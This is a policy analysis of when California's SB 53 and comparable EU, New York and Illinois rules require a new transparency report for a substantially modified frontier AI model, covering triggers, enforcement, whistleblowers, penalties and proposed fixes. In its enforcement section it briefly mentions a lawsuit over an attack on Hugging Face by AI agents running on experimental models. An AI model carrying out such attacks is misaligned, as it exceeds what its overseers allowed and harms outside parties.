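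A company that signs the EU Code of Practice prepares a model report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. The duty applies to models with systemic risk, which EU law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this is a tenth of California's threshold.

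The Code's examples of what can undermine the justification resemble those in OpenAI's framework, but they also include capability gains from new tools or from more computing power at the time of use. This resolves much of the doubt SB 53 leaves about scaffolds and reasoning modes. Changes are judged against the justification in the current report, so small updates add up until the company addresses them.

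Under the Code, the company in the example would probably have to update its report. The scaffold gave the model new tools and much better results on long tasks, and the original justification may well have relied on the model's limited ability to work alone. If the company had tested the first version with a comparable scaffold and allowed a wide safety margin, the justification might still hold and the report might not need an update.

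A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the risk assessment and the update before putting the change on the market. If it learns of a problem in some other way, such as through an incident, it has a reasonable time to respond.

The Code also requires the six-month review that OpenAI describes in its framework, with similar exceptions. One covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already had a full assessment. To qualify, the model must present no materially different risk scenarios, score no higher on relevant quick tests, and have no known differences that could foreseeably raise the risk. A fine-tune that made a chatbot more polite could meet those conditions, but the release in the example could not easily meet them because it has new tools and higher scores.

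For the public, the main weakness of the European rule is that the company sends its report to the European AI Office and has to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The regulator can therefore read the justification and judge whether a change has undermined it, but an outside researcher may see neither the justification nor the update. SB 53's trigger is much vaguer, but it requires the company to publish the report.

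### Europe's rule for companies that modify other companies' models

Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on legal duties as a provider, the EU's term for the company responsible for a model, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This test is separate from the update rule.

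For the example's model, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. An outside company that fine-tuned it with 10^24 operations would use less than a hundredth of that threshold. The company's scaffold would not count toward the threshold, because writing ordinary software is not training.

If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the guidelines substitute a third of the 10^25 threshold for models with systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The example still falls below that, but for a model this large the substitute figure is 40 times lower than the true one. A company that could not find out the original compute might therefore take on duties that a better-informed competitor would avoid.

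The one-third compute test does not apply when the original developer modifies its own model. The guidelines treat the developer's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the developer's existing duties continue. A lab that fine-tuned its own model therefore cannot cite the one-third figure as a reason not to update its model report. The figure would also be a poor definition of "substantially modified" under SB 53, because fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals can take a tiny fraction of the original compute.

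SB 1047's limits had the same purpose as the one-third test. While lawmakers were drafting SB 53, the trade groups asked them to clarify that a model's original developer is not the developer of a version someone else has modified. The final Act does not directly address the point.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had no equivalent of California's trigger for a new report. When California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared the two bills in July 2025, it listed the report on deployed models as one of the main features that SB 53 had and RAISE lacked. New York's lawmakers later rewrote their act to closely follow SB 53's wording, including the reference to a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model. The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, appears to leave that phrase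 undefined, as SB 53 does.

The answer for the example is therefore just as uncertain in New York. Because New York copied the phrase, a developer can use one report for both states. But the two states' courts could interpret the phrase differently, and a cautious company would then have to follow the broader interpretation. The amended Act gives oversight to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services. If that office issued guidance on modified models, the guidance would not bind a California court, but it would be the first official attempt to explain the phrase, and companies would probably follow it in both states.

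Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. Mondaq's summary describes it as similar to California's law, but that does not establish that Illinois uses the same trigger or leaves it undefined. If it does both, developers will face the same question in a third state.

### Certainty and coverage

Compute limits usually give the company doing the training more certainty than any other approach. Outsiders gain much less, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used. The limits also miss changes that need little or no training, including most of the cases that have caused trouble. They are a sensible way to decide which of two companies should be responsible for a model, but they don't work well for deciding whether the public needs new information about it.

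SB 1047 would have closed much of that gap by counting copies changed without fine-tuning and copies combined with other software, though not copies whose only change was fine-tuning that cost $10 million or less. Nobody would have had to argue about whether a change was substantial. A rule that broad works for a duty to keep safeguards in place, which should apply to all copies. But it would require far too many public reports if used to trigger them, since each new integration would need one.

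AB 2013's standard covers a wide range of changes and has a practical advantage over a risk test because customers can observe functionality and performance. However, it leads to many reports on harmless improvements. The European update rule best fits the purpose of a risk report and accounts for scaffolds, safeguards and gradual change. But it depends on the company's own justification, so it works well only if someone outside the company can read and challenge that justification.

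California could combine the better parts of these definitions without much new text. The Legislature could define a substantial modification as one that materially changes the model's capabilities or safeguards, or undermines the risk assessment in the last published report. It could also state whether scaffolds sold with the model count. "Materially" would still require judgment, but the developer in the example would at least know which questions to answer before the release.

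| Law | Trigger | Measure | Baseline | Scaffolds | Deadline | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Releasing or using a covered model or derivative | Compute and cost for fine-tuned copies | Original covered model | Count | Before release or use | A derivative, because of the scaffold; no new public report |
| California AB 2013 | Public release of a system or a substantial modification | Material change in functionality or performance | Not stated | Count as part of the system | Before release | New training-data summary |
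| EU Code of Practice | Justification for accepting risk materially undermined | Risk | Justification in the current report | Count if they materially change capability or use | Before release, for deliberate changes | Probably an updated report to the AI Office |
| EU guidelines for modifiers | Another company modifies the model | More than a third of original training compute | Original model | Do not count | When the modified model goes on the market | Modifier does not become a provider |
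| New York RAISE Act, as amended | New or substantially modified frontier model | Apparently undefined | Not stated | Unclear | Before or at release | Uncertain |
| California SB 53 | New or substantially modified frontier model | Undefined; large developers describe their own test | Not stated | Probably do not count | Before or at release | Uncertain |

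## Who can challenge a decision not to report

Only California's Attorney General can seek the penalty that SB 53 sets for a missing report. Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue fine-tunes a model already above the compute threshold, and the model's success rate in the company's simulated network attacks rises from 40% in the last published report to 55%. A manager writes a memo calling the change insubstantial, and the company releases the update under the old name without a report. The Attorney General would have to hear about the update from someone before seeking a penalty.

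### Who could find out

The employees who ran the tests know the most. The Act, as reproduced by AGORA, protects a "covered employee," meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That person may take a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority to investigate it. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act and does not also have to believe that the update is dangerous, which helps in a dispute over a missing document.

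An employee who claims retaliation must show that the complaint contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. A large developer must run an internal channel for anonymous complaints and share the complaints with its officers and directors every quarter.

An engineer who fine-tuned the model but has no safety duties is not a covered employee, though California's general whistleblower law still applies. The new protections do not cover disclosures to journalists. An earlier draft of the bill protected contractors, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final Act covers only employees.

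Excluding contractors makes outside testing a weaker check, because a tester who learns that a company skipped a report may depend on that company for future work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reported.

Customers and independent researchers may notice that the model behaves differently, but they can't see the 55% result or the memo. Reporters and watchdogs can more easily challenge a decision not to report when it involves a named release, such as the Deep Think upgrade, than when it involves an unannounced update.

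Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of internal risk, and one of these could describe the updated model before its release. But the office might not recognize the summary as evidence, because the Act doesn't require it to compare the summaries with published reports and restricts access to them to staff with a specific need to know. The public can report critical safety incidents to the office, but a missing transparency report doesn't count as one. Anyone can also write to the Attorney General, but the Act doesn't require the Attorney General to investigate.

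### The penalty and its limits

Under section 22757.15, a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it fails to comply with its own framework, makes a false or misleading statement that the Act prohibits, or fails to report a critical safety incident.

The Act does not specify how to count violations. If each release counts as one violation, a company that skipped reports on four updates would owe at most $4 million. The Attorney General could try to double that by arguing that each release also violated the company's framework, though a court might object to penalizing the same omission twice.

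Section 22757.15 sets no penalty for a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish the basic report. The Attorney General may still be able to sue it under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful" business practices. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) predicts that AB 2013, the training-data law, will be enforced this way. The same argument could work for SB 53, because section 5(c) of the bill preserves remedies under existing law.

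A small developer would reply that the Legislature chose to penalize only large companies, and that using a general law to penalize smaller ones would defeat that choice. This is a good argument against a large penalty but a weaker one against a court order to publish the missing report, since the Act plainly requires smaller developers to publish it.

The Unfair Competition Law might also let people other than the Attorney General sue. SB 53 reserves only its own civil penalty for the Attorney General. Some local prosecutors can bring unfair competition cases, as can private plaintiffs who have lost money or property. A customer could claim to have paid more for the model than it was worth without a report, but that loss would be difficult to quantify.

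### Two claims about the same update

The Attorney General could claim that the company owed a report because the model was in fact substantially modified. The Attorney General could also claim that the company did not follow the test in its own framework, and either claim could succeed without the other.

| | The model was substantially modified | The company did not follow its framework |
|---|---|---|
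| Source of the duty | Section 22757.12(c) | Section 22757.12(a) and the published framework |
| What the Attorney General must prove | A covered developer deployed a substantially modified frontier model without a timely report | The framework called for a step or a report, and the company left it out |
| Most useful evidence | Test results for the new version and the last reported one | The framework in force that day, with internal records of the decision |
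| Company's likely defense | The change was too small to be substantial | The test left the decision to the company's judgment |
| Penalty for a smaller developer under SB 53 | None | None, and it needs no framework |

The second claim depends on how precisely the company wrote its test. If the framework calls for a new report after a ten-point gain over the last reported version, the rise from 40% to 55% proves the violation. If it calls for one when capabilities "materially change," the company can say that its experts reviewed the result and judged it immaterial. The Attorney General would then have to show that the experts were wrong under a standard the company never defined.

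So a company that publishes a precise test takes on more legal risk than one that publishes a vague test, which is a bad incentive in a law meant to produce information. But even a vague test constrains a company somewhat. A company that never compared the update with any earlier version did not apply the test at all. A memo written after the release, or one that overruled the testers to meet a launch date, would also damage the company's case.

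If a framework's test is very vague, the Attorney General could also claim that the framework itself violates the Act because it does not describe how the company decides whether a report is needed. This claim would not require knowing about any particular update, since the framework is on the company's website. OpenAI's framework looks vulnerable to such a claim, for the reasons given earlier. Winning would probably produce a better framework without establishing that any past release needed a report.

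If someone asks about the update and the company answers that its framework required no report, that answer is a statement about its compliance. The Act also penalizes such statements if they are materially false or misleading. Its good-faith exception could protect the answer, but it would not excuse the failure to publish a required report.

### Whether a court would defer to the company

California courts decide for themselves what a statute means. They give some weight to the views of an agency that administers the law, but a regulated company is not an agency and has an interest in the answer. If (a)(6) only requires the company to disclose its method, which seems to be the better reading, a court has no reason to defer to the company on the meaning of "substantially modified."

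The company's judgment would carry more weight on technical facts. If its test had only 20 attack scenarios, the rise from 40% to 55% would mean three more successes, which could easily be chance. The company's researchers could readily explain this, and the Attorney General, who has the burden of proof, would need experts to answer them. Records from before the release would help the company, especially if an outside evaluator had agreed with its conclusion.

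Because the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, a judge reluctant to punish a company for misreading an undefined phrase could rule that a report was due and still impose a small penalty. That would be a sensible result for a first case, since every developer would learn what the phrase means. A settlement would spare both sides the risk of losing but leave the phrase unclear.

### What a company gains by staying silent

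The company in the example takes in $1 million about every four and a half hours. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of paying the full $1 million penalty, the expected cost is $100,000, less than half an hour's revenue. Delaying the update by a week for more testing could easily cost more. The fine alone is therefore a poor deterrent for a company this size, and a weaker one for the largest developers, which earn far more.

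Publishing a report also creates legal exposure, because critics can check, and the Attorney General can challenge, every statement in it about catastrophic risk. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex reminded other companies of this.

A company still has reasons to publish. If it has already tested the update, the report takes little work because it can revise an existing card. Business customers may expect a card before they put a new model into their products. A lawsuit also hurts the company more than the fine does, since it can make internal documents public and damage the company's standing with regulators elsewhere.

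These pressures work best on major launches, where customers expect a model card and competitors publish theirs. For an unannounced update, an employee willing to complain is the check most likely to work. A company that fears a complaint has reason to keep the decision within a small group.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

California Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to have brought a public case over a missing transparency report, and no state agency appears to have issued guidance on when a modified model needs one. The closest case is the lawsuit he filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face by agents running on experimental models.

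The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53's penalty section. The state is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

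The case is about the safety of internal testing, which does not trigger a transparency report. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it had adequate safeguards. He could make a similar argument against a company that said it reported all important updates but did not. The suit also suggests he is willing to use laws with broader remedies than SB 53's.

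The OpenAI case also shows how hard it can be to get internal records. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He alleges that OpenAI answered with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, and no court has ruled on the allegations. Hugging Face had made that attack public within days. An investigation into an unannounced model update would start with much less information, and the company might replace the model before the investigation ended.

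Starting on January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly report on the employee complaints the office has reviewed. The report will contain only anonymized and aggregated information, so the public could learn that employees have complained about missing transparency reports, but not which companies the complaints concern.

### Why the Department of Technology may not fix the gap

Section 22757.14 of SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to recommend updates to only the three definitions that determine who is covered, and "substantially modified" is not one of them. The Governor of California (2025) described this duty more broadly when announcing the law, as recommending "appropriate updates to the law" every year.

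The department inherited that limit when legislators replaced the Attorney General's narrow rulemaking power with an advisory role for the department. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists this replacement among the bill's final changes.

The department could still help indirectly when it reviews the definition of "frontier model" by recommending that the law say whether the term includes safeguards and scaffolds sold with the weights. That would settle many of the hardest cases. It could also mention the trigger, since nothing in the section forbids that. But the department only makes recommendations, and legislators who receive a report on three definitions may see no reason to consider a fourth.

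### The November recommendations and the audit laws

A faster route may be the state's wider effort to strengthen its AI laws. In September 2026, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed the Government Operations Agency to consider whether independent organizations should verify frontier developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The agency's recommendations came out on November 18.

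According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for AI companies and require them to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters reports that the state would also license auditors, consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies choose their own, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes an 85-page plan meant to ensure that audits assess risk accurately and are not merely for show.

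None of the recommendations in these accounts defines a substantially modified model. Verification rules could still address the problem, depending on how legislators write them. An auditor who checks only published reports would have nothing to check in the example. An auditor who follows a model throughout deployment would see the update and could ask for the memo. Baseline standards could go further by replacing each company's own test with a common one.

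The two audit laws that Newsom signed in September create part of the system needed for independent review of a decision not to report. According to a WilmerHale summary on Mondaq, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that check AI models for compliance with applicable laws and standards. Those laws presumably include SB 53, so such an organization could review the decision. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and, from 2029, requires them to keep audit records for at least ten years. Those records could help the Attorney General reconstruct an old decision.

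As WilmerHale describes them, neither law requires a developer to have an auditor review its decision not to report. Newsom's order supports this reading, since it treats mandatory verification as a possible amendment. The order also gives the agency until May 1, 2027, to publish its criteria for verification organizations, so even a company that wanted a review could not use a state-recognized organization before then.

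The recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts. Legislators could introduce bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Possible repairs

The Attorney General could address this most quickly, and without legislation, by publishing an advisory that explains how the office interprets "substantially modified," which earlier version it would compare a model with, and whether a major change in safeguards counts. The advisory would not bind a court, and the office might hesitate to commit to an interpretation before it has seen a real case. But companies would have trouble claiming later that they had no warning.

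A definition in the statute would be firmer, but legislators might choose wording that suits this year's models and fits the next generation badly. They could instead let an agency define the phrase by regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes a related proposal that federal law let agencies set formal standards and enforce them. Developers would object that an agency could keep widening the duty, and the Legislature has already removed a narrower rulemaking power from this bill. A short statutory definition, with the agency limited to adding examples, would answer much of that concern.

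Even a good definition does little about updates nobody outside the company knows about. The most useful change would therefore be to make the short notes suggested earlier compulsory for large developers, and to collect them in a quarterly table of every modified version released without a report. Grouping similar changes would address companies' objection that they make too many to list, and the Act already allows trade secret redactions, which would address their objection that the table would help competitors. A company could still write "minor improvements" in every row, but it would have to defend that as a statement about its compliance.

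*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) proposes a more ambitious "transition report" on how and why an update changed a model's behavior. In its sample report, fine-tuning cut the rate at which a model recommended urgent medical care from 29.0% to 10.8%. Researchers then partly reversed the change inside the model, which raised the rate to 22.6% and helped show where the change had occurred. The sample report presents this as evidence relevant to SB 53 reporting but does not claim that it establishes compliance. This analysis is too much work for every update, and it does not provide a way to determine which changes are substantial. It would be better suited to a large change that a developer cannot explain.

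An outside verifier could check the quarterly table by choosing a few entries and asking for the test results behind them. Checking after release would avoid delaying updates, but the verifier would catch a dangerous update only once it was already out. Having the state assign the verifier would reduce the pressure that Saurous described, but the state would need enough qualified people.

Legislators could also exempt a developer from penalties if it published a precise test for substantial modification and followed it, even if a court later disagreed about a borderline case. But companies might then write precise tests that almost no update could meet, so the protection should apply only to tests that satisfy minimum requirements set by the state.

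Larger penalties would make failing to report more expensive, particularly if they rose with revenue or with each week a report was missing. Legislators should first define what triggers a report, because a heavy fine for misreading an undefined phrase would be unfair and courts would be reluctant to impose it. Penalties for smaller developers are harder to justify because their reports contain no risk assessment, and a court order to publish would be enough.
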